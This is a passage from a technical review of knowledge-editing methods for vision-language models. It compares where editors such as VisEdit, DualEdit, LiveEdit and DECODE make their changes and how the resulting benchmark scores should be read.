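| 10 | 96.36 | 95.79 | 95.60 | 85.83 | 94.72 |
| 15 | 97.69 | 97.48 | 97.08 | 92.20 | 96.89 |
| 19 | 98.83 | 98.63 | 97.90 | 92.30 | 97.53 |
| 25 | 97.54 | 96.97 | 95.87 | 88.63 | 95.80 |
| 30 | 86.22 | 84.18 | 83.62 | 85.98 | 88.00 |

Editing worked best at layer 19, which they had chosen using the contribution measure. They suggest that a change made too early fades before it reaches the layers that determine the answer, and that a change made too late has few layers left in which to affect it.

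Fading can explain only a small part of the pattern, because reliability at layer 0 was already 95.10%. Multimodal locality rose by nearly eight points between layers 0 and 19, twice as much as reliability. The reason may be that the mapper needs a state that represents the whole question. Near the input, the last token's state contains little beyond that token, so the mapper can't use it to identify which pictures or regions the edit concerns.

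The layer 0 result is further evidence that distance from the output didn't cause MEND's low score in BLIP-2's Q-Former. An adapter at layer 0 acts on what the connector produces and is nearly as far from the model's output as the connector is, yet it was highly reliable on the same benchmark.

To find out which parts of VisEdit matter, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time in LLaVA-1.5, again on visual questions.

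| Version | Reliability | Multimodal locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete VisEdit | 95.99 | 94.12 | 96.12 |
| No training towards low strengths on unrelated pictures | 95.50 | 86.72 | 94.09 |
| No training towards high strengths on relevant pictures | 94.13 | 93.71 | 95.05 |
| No training towards the influential regions | 93.70 | 90.18 | 93.89 |
| No influence mapper | 93.13 | 83.84 | 92.29 |
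| No cross-attention | 33.79 | 98.98 | 58.74 |

The mapper adds ten points of multimodal locality but only three of reliability. Training it to follow the influential regions accounts for about four of those ten points, so the attribution analysis seems to have helped. The cross-attention carries the correction, and the edits fail without it.

### DualEdit and the analysis behind it

Shi and colleagues presented DualEdit at the COLM conference in 2025. They argued that VisEdit neglects the text, and began by comparing image and text tokens in LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 examples.

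Text tokens received much more attention on average than visual tokens, though a few visual tokens had high scores. The two averages peaked at different shallow layers. But an average per token understates the image's share of attention, because LLaVA has 576 visual tokens. If the image received half the attention and 20 text tokens shared the other half, each text token would get 2.5% and each visual token only 0.09%.

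They also added random noise to the visual tokens, the text tokens or both at one layer, and measured the KL divergence of the model's output distribution from the original. The sensitive layers differed between visual and text tokens, and the effect of adding noise to both wasn't the sum of the separate effects.

However, noise of the same size may not disturb image and text tokens equally. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* that image features vary on a much larger scale than text states in the early layers of BLIP-2. If the same is true of LLaVA-1.5, a fixed amount of noise disturbs text tokens more than image tokens in the early layers, regardless of how important the text is to the answer.

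DualEdit has one cross-attention adapter for text tokens at layer 16 and another for visual tokens at layer 19, each with its own weights. Like VisEdit's, these adapters use saved states from the edited photo, question and answer. The analysis gives a reason to treat the two kinds of token separately, but Shi and colleagues chose the layers by testing adapters at different depths and comparing reliability.

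The next table shows the results of editing both kinds of token at different depths in BLIP-2, with no limit on when the edit applied.

| Text layer / image layer | Reliability | Text locality | Multimodal locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | 93.50 | 63.65 | 31.32 | 74.91 |
| 5 / 5 | 96.72 | 65.67 | 26.92 | 76.46 |
| 10 / 10 | 97.98 | 81.77 | 67.70 | 88.58 |
| 16 / 19 | 98.29 | 90.53 | 72.02 | 91.36 |
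| 30 / 30 | 54.99 | 88.88 | 56.31 | 60.97 |

The edits were highly reliable at every depth except layer 30. Early edits scored badly because they damaged unrelated answers. On captions, reliability depended more on depth, rising from 79.49% with the earliest adapters to 96.86% at layers 16 and 19.

### What the gate contributes

DualEdit limits this damage with a gate that, like LDKE's switch, uses the cosine similarity between the last-token states of the new input and the original edit. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8 for BLIP-2), both adapters run. Otherwise, the model behaves as it did before the edit. Shi and colleagues also tried comparing the ordinary visual or text tokens, but these didn't separate edited cases from unrelated ones. The last token has access to both the picture and the question, so the gate can in principle respond differently to two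 questions about one photo, which VisEdit's adapter cannot do.

The table compares text-only, image-only and joint edits in BLIP-2 on visual questions and captions. It gives reliability, multimodal locality and the average of all five measures.

| Adapters | Gate | Questions: reliability | Questions: locality | Questions: average | Captions: reliability | Captions: locality | Captions: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
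| Text only, layer 16 | on | 97.79 | 99.88 | 98.48 | 82.61 | 98.85 | 88.74 |
| Image only, layer 19 | on | 95.89 | 99.90 | 97.17 | 94.00 | 100 | 96.23 |
| Both | on | 98.29 | 99.89 | 98.82 | 96.86 | 100 | 97.97 |
| Both | off | 98.29 | 72.02 | 91.36 | 96.86 | 92.05 | 96.38 |

On questions, the gate raised multimodal locality from 72.02% to 99.89%, which accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in the average. The rest came from text locality, which rose from 90.53% to 100%. The gain on captions was much smaller, at 1.59 points on average. (The paper's text reports a gain of 16.20 points, but the scores in its table don't support that figure.)

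With the gate, all three kinds of edit had nearly perfect locality on questions, so the protection comes from the gate and not from the choice to edit the image or the text. Without the gate, multimodal locality was 71.28% for the text adapter and 77.96% for the image adapter. Since the gate prevents most of this loss of locality, an early adapter with a gate might do almost as well as one at layer 19, but the ablation table doesn't include that combination.

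Adding the image adapter to the text adapter improved the average by only 0.34 points on questions, but by more than nine on captions. This difference is understandable, because correcting an answer about a picture may require changing a word or two, whereas a new caption has to describe the whole scene. However, the two adapters also sit at different layers, so the comparison isn't purely between image and text.

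The near-perfect locality scores were measured on MMEdit's unrelated questions. If a user asks the edited question about the CN Tower, the last-token states may be similar enough to open the gate, and locality would then depend on whether the adapters distinguish between the towers.

A strict gate can also block questions that should reflect the edit. In the LDKE experiments, BLIP-2's untrained states had an average similarity of 0.75 for related questions about the edited picture. If DualEdit's states behave similarly, its threshold of 0.8 would keep the gate closed for a typical related question. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would let many unrelated questions through, because their average was 0.68. MMEdit's generality tests use reworded questions and new versions of the image, and these are easier for a gate to match.

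### Two sets of scores for VisEdit

Shi and colleagues' DualEdit paper reports lower scores for VisEdit on visual questions than the VisEdit paper does. The average is 95.16 rather than 97.53 in BLIP-2, and 95.09 rather than 96.12 in LLaVA-1.5. Most of the difference in BLIP-2 comes from multimodal locality, which is 84.90% in the DualEdit paper and 92.30% in the VisEdit paper. The averages on captions are closer, at 95.51 and 96.10 for BLIP-2 and 95.90 and 95.94 for LLaVA-1.5.

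The scores for the other baselines match those in the VisEdit paper, so Shi and colleagues probably reran only VisEdit. Training time may explain some of the gap. Chen and colleagues trained VisEdit for up to 200,000 steps, but Shi and colleagues may have capped it at 50,000, the limit they used for DualEdit.

How useful the text adapter appears depends on which VisEdit results serve as the baseline. On BLIP-2's visual questions, DualEdit's average is 3.66 points above VisEdit's in one set of results and 1.29 in the other. In the figures from VisEdit's developers, VisEdit is slightly more reliable than DualEdit (98.83% against 98.29%), and DualEdit's advantage comes entirely from locality and a small gain in image generality. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with the same gate added to VisEdit.

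Das and Jena (2026) reused the lower figures in *DSCA*, where they compared their own editor with single-edit scores for VisEdit and DualEdit copied from the DualEdit paper. DSCA also changes internal representations, but it sorts them into clusters, each standing for a concept, and limits a correction to a few directions within the relevant cluster. It averaged 98.50 on visual questions with LLaVA-1.5, against 97.84 for DualEdit. This 0.66-point lead is smaller than the gap between the two published VisEdit scores for that model.

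### Why late layers work here when tracing pointed to early ones

Basu and colleagues located the recall of facts about pictured entities in layers 1 to 4, while VisEdit worked best at layer 19. In *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) attached a related editor, LiveEdit, to different layers of BLIP-2 and made 1,000 edits each time. Performance improved up to layer 21, close to VisEdit's best layer, and then declined slightly. The results for both editors are compatible with the early-layer tracing because the experiments change different things and measure different effects.

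Basu and colleagues changed only the question in their trace, so it couldn't show any effect at the visual tokens, where VisEdit makes its changes. Their editor, MultEdit, has to make its correction in the early layers for a separate reason. Later attention layers must carry that correction from a question word to the last token.

The contribution measure used for VisEdit favours late layers for a different reason. It counts only what a module adds directly to the score of the answer word. If an early MLP retrieved "Seattle" in a form that later layers had to convert into a word, the later layers would get most of the credit. A late peak therefore doesn't show that the model retrieves the fact late.

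An adapter's success doesn't show where the fact is stored either, because the adapter supplies the answer itself. The saved states include the tokens of the new answer, so the adapter only has to put that information where the last token can still attend to it. VisEdit was 86.22% reliable even at layer 30, with hardly any layers left to process the altered image representations. BLIP-2 is unlikely to use image information that late normally, so the adapter can probably make the model use information at a depth where it usually wouldn't.

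For LiveEdit, Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers haven't yet processed the input enough for the editor to find the relevant features, and that the model's answer is already largely fixed in the last layers. This is a reason to put an adapter in the later middle layers, regardless of what the model stores there.

MMEdit's visual questions mostly concern things visible in the picture, such as the sport someone is playing, and seldom require a stored fact about a named landmark. A layer sweep on questions that do, such as which city the Space Needle is in, would show whether layer 19 is also a good place to correct the recall step.

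### Longer series of edits and newer models

VisEdit and DualEdit handle one correction at a time. LiveEdit extends the approach to many by creating a small module, called an expert, for each edit. An expert consists of two narrow matrices, U and V, which change the states at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + Σ w · ReLU(h Uᵀ) V

The sum runs over the experts that seem relevant to the input, and w is the weight of each one. Unlike VisEdit, LiveEdit applies this to text tokens as well as visual tokens. To select experts, it first filters out those whose pictures don't match the new picture in the features relevant to the question. It then weights the rest by how similar their questions are to the new one.

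After 1,000 edits to BLIP-2, LiveEdit was 94.42% reliable on MMEdit's visual questions, with multimodal locality of 97.38%. Locality fell to 75.66% when Chen and colleagues averaged the selected experts without comparing the questions, and to 84.77% when the filter used a summary of the whole picture instead of the features relevant to the question. As with DualEdit, much of the locality comes from deciding when to apply an edit.

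An editor that changes weights can be more reliable over a long series of edits. Li and colleagues compared LiveEdit with their own method, M-ORE, which makes small weight changes in the language layers and the projection layer. After 100 edits to LLaVA-1.5, M-ORE's reliability was 97.43% on visual questions and 94.64% on captions, compared with 90.22% and 78.49% for LiveEdit. LiveEdit had higher multimodal locality, at 95.27% against 91.90% on questions and 96.76% against 89.71% on captions. M-ORE's memory use stays constant, while LiveEdit has to store another expert for every edit.

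Locality scores also don't measure whether an editor harms the model's general abilities. Das and Jena tested edited versions of LLaVA-1.5 for hallucinated objects, which are things a caption mentions but the picture doesn't contain. The hallucination score was 20.8 with DualEdit, 21.1 with LiveEdit and 15.9 with DSCA (lower is better). Their table has no row for the unedited model, so the scores don't show how much harm, if any, each editor did.

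*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes LiveEdit among its five baselines, but not VisEdit or DualEdit. Much of the other work still uses models from 2023, such as LLaVA-1.5 in DSCA's editing tests, but *ReasonEdit* (2026) tests editors on the newer Qwen3-VL, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL combines visual features from several levels with the text representations, whereas LLaVA-1.5 feeds in a single set of projected features. Anyone using VisEdit or DualEdit with Qwen3-VL should repeat the layer sweep, because the detailed results favouring layers 16 to 21 all come from BLIP-2.

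## Separate routes for image questions and text questions

VisEdit changes only visual tokens, so it can't correct an answer to a typed question. The language backbone's weights help answer both typed questions and questions about pictures, but an edit there can still work for one and fail for the other. Fu and colleagues attribute this to separate storage, arguing that a model uses one group of neurons when the user names the Space Needle and another when the user shows a photo of it. If so, someone editing the backbone still has two places to change. The researchers did find different neurons for the two kinds of question, but their editing results suggest that the two routes overlap more than the neuron counts imply.

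### How DECODE scores neurons

A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector w to the model's internal state, multiplied by its activation o. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, measured how strongly each neuron pushes the model towards an output word t:

contribution = o × (w · v_t)

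Here v_t is the vector that the model's output matrix uses to score the word t. If w · v_t is 0.6 for "Seattle", a neuron with an activation of 2 adds 1.2 to that word's raw score.

Pan and colleagues' measure counts only the direct effect that neurons at the last token of the prompt have on the output. It leaves out the contribution of attention. Like the measure behind VisEdit, it does not count a neuron that retrieves "Seattle" at an earlier word.

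DECODE, the editor that Fu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses this score to choose which neurons to change. They adapted questions from MMKE-Bench, the benchmark by Du and colleagues, and put each one in three forms:

- **Text only:** "Which city is the Space Needle in?"
- **Image:** a photo with "Which city is the building in the photo in?"
- **Combined:** the same photo with "Which city is the Space Needle in?"

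For each form, they ranked all the MLP neurons in the backbone and compared the top 50, 100 and 1,000.

### Different neurons, but for what reason?

In InstructBLIP, the top-50 neuron sets for text and image questions had an overlap of only 0.018, or one or two shared neurons at most. The overlap was still only 0.022 for the top 1,000. The sets for image and combined questions, however, had an overlap of about 0.93. The important neurons for text questions were mostly in deep layers, while those for image and combined questions were in shallower ones.

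In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, by contrast, the top neurons were mainly in deep layers for all three forms, so questions about pictures do not always shift them to shallower layers. The overlap between the text and image sets was also very small in LLaVA-1.5, but around 0.3 in Qwen-VL.

The 0.93 figure is hard to explain by how the model identifies the entity. The combined question names the entity, as the text-only question does, yet it activates almost the same top neurons as the image question, which doesn't name it. Fu and colleagues conclude that the picture takes over the retrieval of the fact. But any image in the prompt, whatever it shows, might change which neurons are active at the last token. Pairing the text-only question with a blank picture would test this. If the top neurons still matched those for the image question, they would reflect the presence of an image rather than how the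 model found the fact.

The top neurons also don't look like records of particular facts. One example question asks for an Angora rabbit's country of origin. In LLaVA, the top neuron for both the text and combined questions promotes words such as "country", "nations" and "USA". In InstructBLIP, the top neuron for the text question promotes names of countries, while the top neuron for the image and combined questions promotes "hole", "golf" and "course". A neuron like this last one may be active for many pictures, and a few such neurons could produce a high overlap between the image and combined sets. Comparing the sets for photos of different entities would show how many of the neurons are specific to the rabbit.

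### Editing both sets of neurons

DECODE adds a trained offset to the output vector w of each selected neuron. It edits the text set using the text-only question and the image set using the image question, one after the other. The main experiments used the top 20 neurons per set in InstructBLIP and the top 40 in the other two models. The loss for each stage is

−log P(new answer) + λ × KL(edited outputs, original outputs)

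The KL term measures how far the edit moves the model's output distribution. As printed, the formula applies this term to the edited question itself, so it limits the size of the edit but does not specifically protect the answers to other questions.

The methods compared with DECODE include FiNE, from *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which also locates and edits individual neurons but was designed for text-only models. Each table cell gives the result for text-only questions first, then for questions with an image. Reliability is the percentage of exact matches. Locality here is the similarity between outputs before and after the edit, so it isn't comparable with the locality figures from other papers.

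| Method | InstructBLIP: reliability | InstructBLIP: locality | LLaVA: reliability | LLaVA: locality | Qwen-VL: reliability | Qwen-VL: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.2 / 99.4 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 21.1 / 20.4 | 98.2 / 98.8 | 0.7 / 7.0 |
| SERAC | 28.1 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 26.6 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 27.8 / 99.8 | 96.2 / 97.9 |
| In-context editing | 10.8 / 3.8 | 2.5 / 1.6 | 36.5 / 13.1 | 9.2 / 38.1 | 84.7 / 25.2 | 43.6 / 72.8 |
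| FiNE | 68.3 / 86.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 92.7 / 97.0 | 28.0 / 34.1 | 79.8 / 92.3 | 18.8 / 18.2 |
| DECODE | 96.3 / 91.7 | 46.1 / 45.5 | 94.5 / 91.1 | 54.3 / 55.8 | 92.7 / 97.6 | 68.5 / 93.9 |

DECODE has the best average in all three models, though it beats fine-tuning by only 1.4 points in InstructBLIP. It is reliable for both kinds of question and does less damage than fine-tuning and, in most cases, less than FiNE. In-context editing does better under a looser rule that accepts the answer anywhere in the reply, scoring 66% and 63% in InstructBLIP.

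The results for the other methods are weak evidence of separate storage. SERAC has by far the largest drop from image questions to text questions, but this shows only that its classifier didn't connect the two forms of the question. FiNE loses 18 points in InstructBLIP but only four in LLaVA, where the overlap between the neuron sets is also very small. Fine-tuning succeeds on both kinds of question in every model, although its poor locality suggests it may make the new answer likely everywhere.

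Fu and colleagues also measured reliability after each stage of DECODE, which tests the separation more directly. The table again gives text-only questions first.

| Neurons edited | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Text set only | 88.7 / 60.7 | 65.9 / 25.8 |
| Image set only | 86.7 / 84.0 | 63.9 / 88.5 |
| Both, in the better order | 96.3 / 91.7 | 94.5 / 91.1 |

In LLaVA, editing only the image set corrected 63.9% of the answers to text-only questions, almost as many as editing only the text set. Editing the image set after the text set raised reliability on text-only questions from 65.9% to 94.5%. Changes to the "image" neurons therefore strongly affect text answers. Editing the text set had less effect on image questions, where the score was 25.8%, and without scores for the unedited models it is unclear whether the edit had any effect on them.

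The InstructBLIP figures need more caution because the row for editing the image set alone is almost identical to another row in the paper, for editing both sets with the text set first. One of them may be a copying error. The comparison of edit locations also lacks a control with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, so DECODE's success may come as much from training on both forms of the question as from finding the right neurons.

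### When the old entity takes on the new name

An image edit can also change text answers that it should leave alone. Suppose an edit makes a model identify a photo of the actor Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten. The edited model may then answer "Joseph Cotten" to the text question "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" Wu and colleagues described this error in May 2026 and called it Entity Identity Confusion.

Their benchmark, EC-Bench, contains 1,545 edits based on VLKEB. Besides the usual measures, it has three diagnostic tests:

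- The confusion test asks about the old entity by name, without a picture, and measures how often the model gives the new entity's name.
- The old-binding test shows the edited picture with a question such as which role the man is best known for. Option A fits the old entity and option B the new one.
- The new-binding test shows the picture and asks an open question about the new entity, such as where the person died.

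The next table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 language layers numbered from 0. All figures are percentages, and lower is better for confusion.

| Edit | New name for the picture | Confusion | Facts about the new entity | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 99.9 | 26.1 | 54.6 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 5 | 99.5 | 45.1 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
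| Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| MEND, projector | 70.7 | 26.1 | 54.3 | 48.1 |
| MEND, layers 15–17 | 98.6 | 59.7 | 43.9 | 97.2 |
| MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 38.8 | 86.8 |

The unedited model scores 26.1% on confusion because the test gives credit for each matching token and supplies the correct tokens before it. For example, if the expected answer is "County Waterford", a model can get credit for "County" alone. The projector edits can't change this score because the test uses no picture.

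Wu and colleagues attribute the confusion to editing in the last layers, the usual site. By then, they argue, the model has already recognised the picture as Jack Webb. An edit there leaves that recognition in place and adds a false link from "Jack Webb" to "Joseph Cotten", which also affects typed questions. They propose editing before the identity has formed. Fine-tuning successive layers of LLaVA caused little confusion in the first few layers, but confusion rose steeply through the middle and late ones.

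MEND worked considerably better when it edited earlier layers. Editing layers 15–17, which the paper calls "shallow" although they are in the middle of the network, was almost as reliable as editing layers 29–31, with less confusion and better locality. In MiniGPT-4, moving MEND to layers 1–3 reduced confusion from 94.2% to 42.9%, but it also reduced how often the edited model gave the new name for the picture, from 99.4% to 87.2%.

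The results also add to the evidence that MEND has difficulty editing a connector. It was 28 points less reliable in LLaVA's projector than in the late language layers, while fine-tuning was equally reliable at both sites. In the projector, MEND also preserved more answers about other images than fine-tuning did, as expected if its locality training limits how far it can change the projector. The main table for MiniGPT-4 adds no evidence, because its row for MEND in the Q-Former duplicates the row for fine-tuning. In the supplementary results, the average probability of the new name after a MEND edit was 81.9% in the Q-Former and 99.0% in the late language layers.

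A simpler explanation for the confusion is that the edit is tied mainly to the words "Who is the actor". The confusion question is the edit question with "Jack Webb" in place of "featured in this image", so such an edit would give "Joseph Cotten" for both without linking the two men. This would resemble transient blindness, in which an edited model makes too little use of the picture. A control question about a third person, such as "Who is the actor Lily Tomlin?", would distinguish the two explanations. If the answer is again "Joseph Cotten", the edit has attached the new name to the wording.

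The old-binding test is also flawed, because it always puts the old entity's answer in option A. A model that chose A every time would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 50%. MEND's edits barely changed LLaVA's score on this test, but that may partly reflect a preference for A. Swapping the options in half of the questions would remove this problem.

The open questions in the new-binding test don't have this flaw, and they still show that a model often gets the facts wrong after learning a new name. Newer models have the same weakness. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* edited Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 to correct their failures to recognise things such as musical instruments. In a sample of factual questions about the edited pictures, 85% to 88% of the answers stayed the same. Among the rest, the edits made nearly as many answers wrong as they corrected.

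### From a text edit to an image question

In *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (ICCV 2025), Fang, Wang and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction. They edited a fact using text alone, for example changing the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* from John Fowles to William Gibson. They then showed the model a picture of the book and asked who wrote it.

The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5. The last column, which they call stability, shows how often the model answers correctly when asked the same kind of question about a picture of a different entity, such as another book.

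| Method | Text question | Image question | Different entity, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 |
| In-context editing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 46.1 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 57.9 |

ROME's drop from 97.8% to 30.6% is the closest available test of the prediction that an edit keyed to an entity's name will often fail when a picture replaces the name. The test isn't clean, because LLaVA may not have recognised every picture. Fine-tuning appears to transfer almost perfectly, but the last column suggests that much of this success comes from giving the new answer to any similar question. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned with images instead of text, stability fell to 6.5%. This experiment is close to the control that EC-Bench lacks, and its result makes the wording-based explanation more plausible.

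To explain the differences, they used the attribution method from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). The method raises one neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and adds up the gradients of the answer's probability along the way. Neurons above a threshold count as "knowledge neurons" for that question. The researchers then calculated

overlap = (neurons shared by the text and image questions) / (neurons for the image question)

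ROME's text edits carried over to image questions 75.7% of the time when the overlap was at least 0.15, but only 1.5% of the time when it was 0.05 or less. This suggests that shared neurons help an edit to transfer. But a model that doesn't recognise the book will tend to use different neurons for its picture, so failed recognition could cause both the low overlap and the failed transfer.

Fine-tuning was over 99% reliable in both groups. In the low-overlap group, the overlap after editing was 0.21 with fine-tuning and 0.04 with ROME. Low overlap at the start therefore doesn't prevent a text edit from changing image answers, and the edit can change which neurons the two questions share. In ROME's high-overlap group, most edits carried over even though the questions shared, on average, fewer than a fifth of these neurons (0.18).

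Some of ROME's transfer may also be spillover. ROME's reliability on the edited image question was 79% when the model wrongly gave the edited answer for a different entity, and 35% when the model answered correctly about that other entity.

### Separate storage or separate access?

Different neurons at the last token need not mean separate storage. Suppose one early neuron supplies "Seattle" for both kinds of question, and attention carries the result to the last token. There, neuron B turns it into a word if the prompt is text only, and neuron C does so if the prompt includes an image. Selecting last-token neurons by contribution score would give B for text questions and C for image questions, an overlap of zero, although the model stores the city only once. Editing the early neuron would correct both answers, while editing B would correct only the answer to the text question.

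In text-only models, *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) found that MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers activate the deep neurons that directly affect the prediction. High-scoring neurons may therefore be the last step in forming an answer.

These neurons may also have more to do with word choice than with facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar in BERT, an earlier language model. They found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". They argue that MLP weights hold patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge. One of DECODE's failures fits this description. In an edit about a New World warbler, the selected neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker".

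In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models use different components for the image and text versions of the same task. They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, including factual questions about people and landmarks. For each version of a task, they found the smallest set of neurons and attention heads that reproduced over 80% of the model's performance. After correction for chance, the two sets shared an average of 12% of their components at the question words and 38% at the last token.

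The researchers then swapped parts of the sets between the two versions. Swapping the components at the question words or the last token barely changed performance, so these components were largely interchangeable despite their low overlap. This is strong evidence that different neurons at the last token do not imply separate storage.

Facts for image and text questions could still be stored separately at the name and the image. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the components there, performance fell to the level of randomly chosen components. In text-only models, much of the recall happens at the name. The swapped components might hold different facts, or they might just process different kinds of input. The swap also ignored the components' exact positions, which may have made it harder for them to work after the exchange.

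Other evidence points towards shared recall, at least in some models. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis (2024)* proposes that models represent text and images in a common space in their middle layers, and includes LLaVA as an example. Paraselli and colleagues, who traced stored answers about pictured entities to early-to-middle MLPs, also tested named entities. When they blocked attention from the name to the false statement in the prompt, the model moved back towards its stored answer. Most of this change disappeared when they also kept the MLP outputs at the name fixed at their values from before the block. The same range of layers therefore seems to matter for both names and pictures, but those layers could still contain separate neurons for each.

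LLaVA may be a partial exception. Venhoff and colleagues argue that it recognises pictured entities too late for its early layers to recall facts about them. If so, its later layers may hold second copies of some facts.

The failed image questions from the ROME experiment could help settle the matter. If LLaVA still names John Fowles when shown the book, the old fact has survived the text edit. It could be in other weights, which an editor would also have to change, or in the same weights under a different key, which would require a second edit at the same site. If LLaVA names neither author, it probably never recognised the book, and the failure doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

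## Matching the site to the kind of error

Choosing the language backbone works fairly well for correcting factual errors. The best site for correcting a recognition error is not always the vision side, because it depends on whether the model needs to use the new name in further answers or to give it for new pictures.

### Separating the two errors

*MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the two errors misrecognition and misreading. In its example, a model mistakes the footballer Lionel Messi for Alexis Mac Allister in a photo. Teaching the model that Mac Allister plays for Messi's club, Inter Miami, would correct its answer about the player's club for this photo, just as teaching it that the CN Tower is in Seattle would correct its answer about the Space Needle's location.

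To catch such mistakes, they treat a fact about a picture as a combination of two simpler ones:

(photo, Space Needle) × (Space Needle, city, Seattle) = (photo, city, Seattle)

Their benchmark has three types of edit:

- A recognition edit changes the name the model gives for a picture, for example to *The Pilgrim's Progress* for a picture of another book.
- A fact edit changes a fact about a named entity, for example by making Sanskrit the language of *Invisible Man*.
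- A picture-fact edit changes the same kind of fact through a question about a picture, and includes a reason which implies that the entity itself is the same.

They also measure consistency, which is whether the model's related answers agree with the edit. After the recognition edit, the model should say that the book in the picture was written in English. After the fact edit, it should answer "Sanskrit" when shown *Invisible Man*. After the picture-fact edit, it should answer "Sanskrit" when given the title.

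In the ACL version of *MC-MKE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied fine-tuning and MEND to either the connector, which they label "Vision", or the language model. They did not test MEND on LLaVA-OneVision. Each cell below gives reliability, locality and consistency in percent.

| Edit and model | Fine-tuning, connector | Fine-tuning, last language layer | MEND, connector | MEND, language model |
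|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, InstructBLIP | 89.6 / 0.3 / 38.1 | 98.5 / 0.0 / 9.1 | 32.4 / 93.2 / 18.4 | 88.6 / 53.2 / 9.5 |
| Recognition, MiniGPT-v2 | 98.0 / 66.4 / 16.7 | 95.8 / 0.6 / 8.7 | 7.6 / 56.7 / 11.4 | 26.5 / 67.3 / 4.5 |
| Recognition, LLaVA-OneVision | 99.7 / 83.2 / 43.6 | 100 / 0.8 / 10.6 | – | – |
| Fact, InstructBLIP | 91.8 / 4.2 / 87.6 | 99.5 / 4.0 / 90.4 | 13.6 / 95.0 / 3.9 | 66.5 / 79.3 / 55.9 |
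| Fact, MiniGPT-v2 | 98.8 / 24.8 / 31.7 | 97.4 / 2.0 / 91.2 | 4.4 / 93.5 / 2.7 | 2.9 / 77.0 / 3.3 |
| Fact, LLaVA-OneVision | 99.7 / 67.9 / 12.0 | 100 / 2.8 / 98.8 | – | – |
| Picture-fact, InstructBLIP | 84.8 / 2.8 / 76.4 | 91.7 / 4.9 / 86.5 | 24.1 / 85.9 / 5.5 | 70.6 / 64.8 / 50.5 |
| Picture-fact, MiniGPT-v2 | 99.0 / 73.7 / 24.1 | 88.5 / 2.0 / 84.3 | 6.2 / 76.0 / 2.1 | 34.2 / 67.3 / 6.7 |
| Picture-fact, LLaVA-OneVision | 96.4 / 85.1 / 5.0 | 99.3 / 2.8 / 98.9 | – | – |

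The rule holds in every row when edits are judged by consistency. Connector edits do better for recognition, and language-model edits do better for both kinds of fact. The rule often fails when edits are judged by reliability. For example, MEND's recognition edits worked far more often in the language model than in the connector.

Some of the consistency gap for recognition edits comes from overtraining. With locality near zero, the fine-tuned language layer probably gave the new name in reply to almost any question, even one about the book's language, to which "The Pilgrim's Progress" is a wrong answer. MEND's results in InstructBLIP are better evidence that the edit site matters. In the language model, MEND preserved about half of the unrelated answers and still reached only 9.5% consistency. In the connector it reached 18.4%, although only a third of its edits worked. Some of these follow-up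 answers may have been correct by chance, because MEND's consistency in MiniGPT-v2's connector was higher than its reliability. Even the best connector edits failed on more than half of the follow-up questions.

For fact edits, by contrast, overtraining can raise the consistency score, because the right answer to the consistency question is the word the editor has just taught. A model that answers "Sanskrit" to everything scores 100%. The models with fine-tuned language layers, which had locality of 2% to 5%, may have come close to doing this, a concern Zhang and colleagues also raise. MEND in InstructBLIP again gives the clearest result, with 55.9% consistency and 79.3% locality.

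The high reliability of connector edits to textual facts is an artefact of the test. The connector runs only when there is an image, so these edits can't affect a question asked without one, but Zhang and colleagues paired each text question with a black image. The edits may also have depended on the black image itself, because consistency in LLaVA-OneVision was only 12.0% when a real picture replaced it.

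InstructBLIP's connector takes the question as input. Fine-tuning it on recognition edits gave a text generality of 24.1%, compared with 98.1% in MiniGPT-v2 and 96.4% in LLaVA-OneVision, so the edit seems tied to the original wording. It still changed answers about other pictures, with locality at 0.3%.

Zhang and colleagues kept only facts that three models answered correctly in every form, so their edits replace right answers with wrong ones. This makes the consistency test fair, because the models already have the other facts they need. But a model that makes a real error in recognising a book may lack the features that identify it, which a model that recognises the book has.

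### Correcting real recognition errors

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* compares editing the connector with editing the last language layer on real errors, such as instruments and dishes the models had failed to recognise. The researchers chose a separate learning rate for each site, and both sites reached nearly perfect reliability, so the comparison of side effects is fairer than most. The table gives the connector first and the language layer second.

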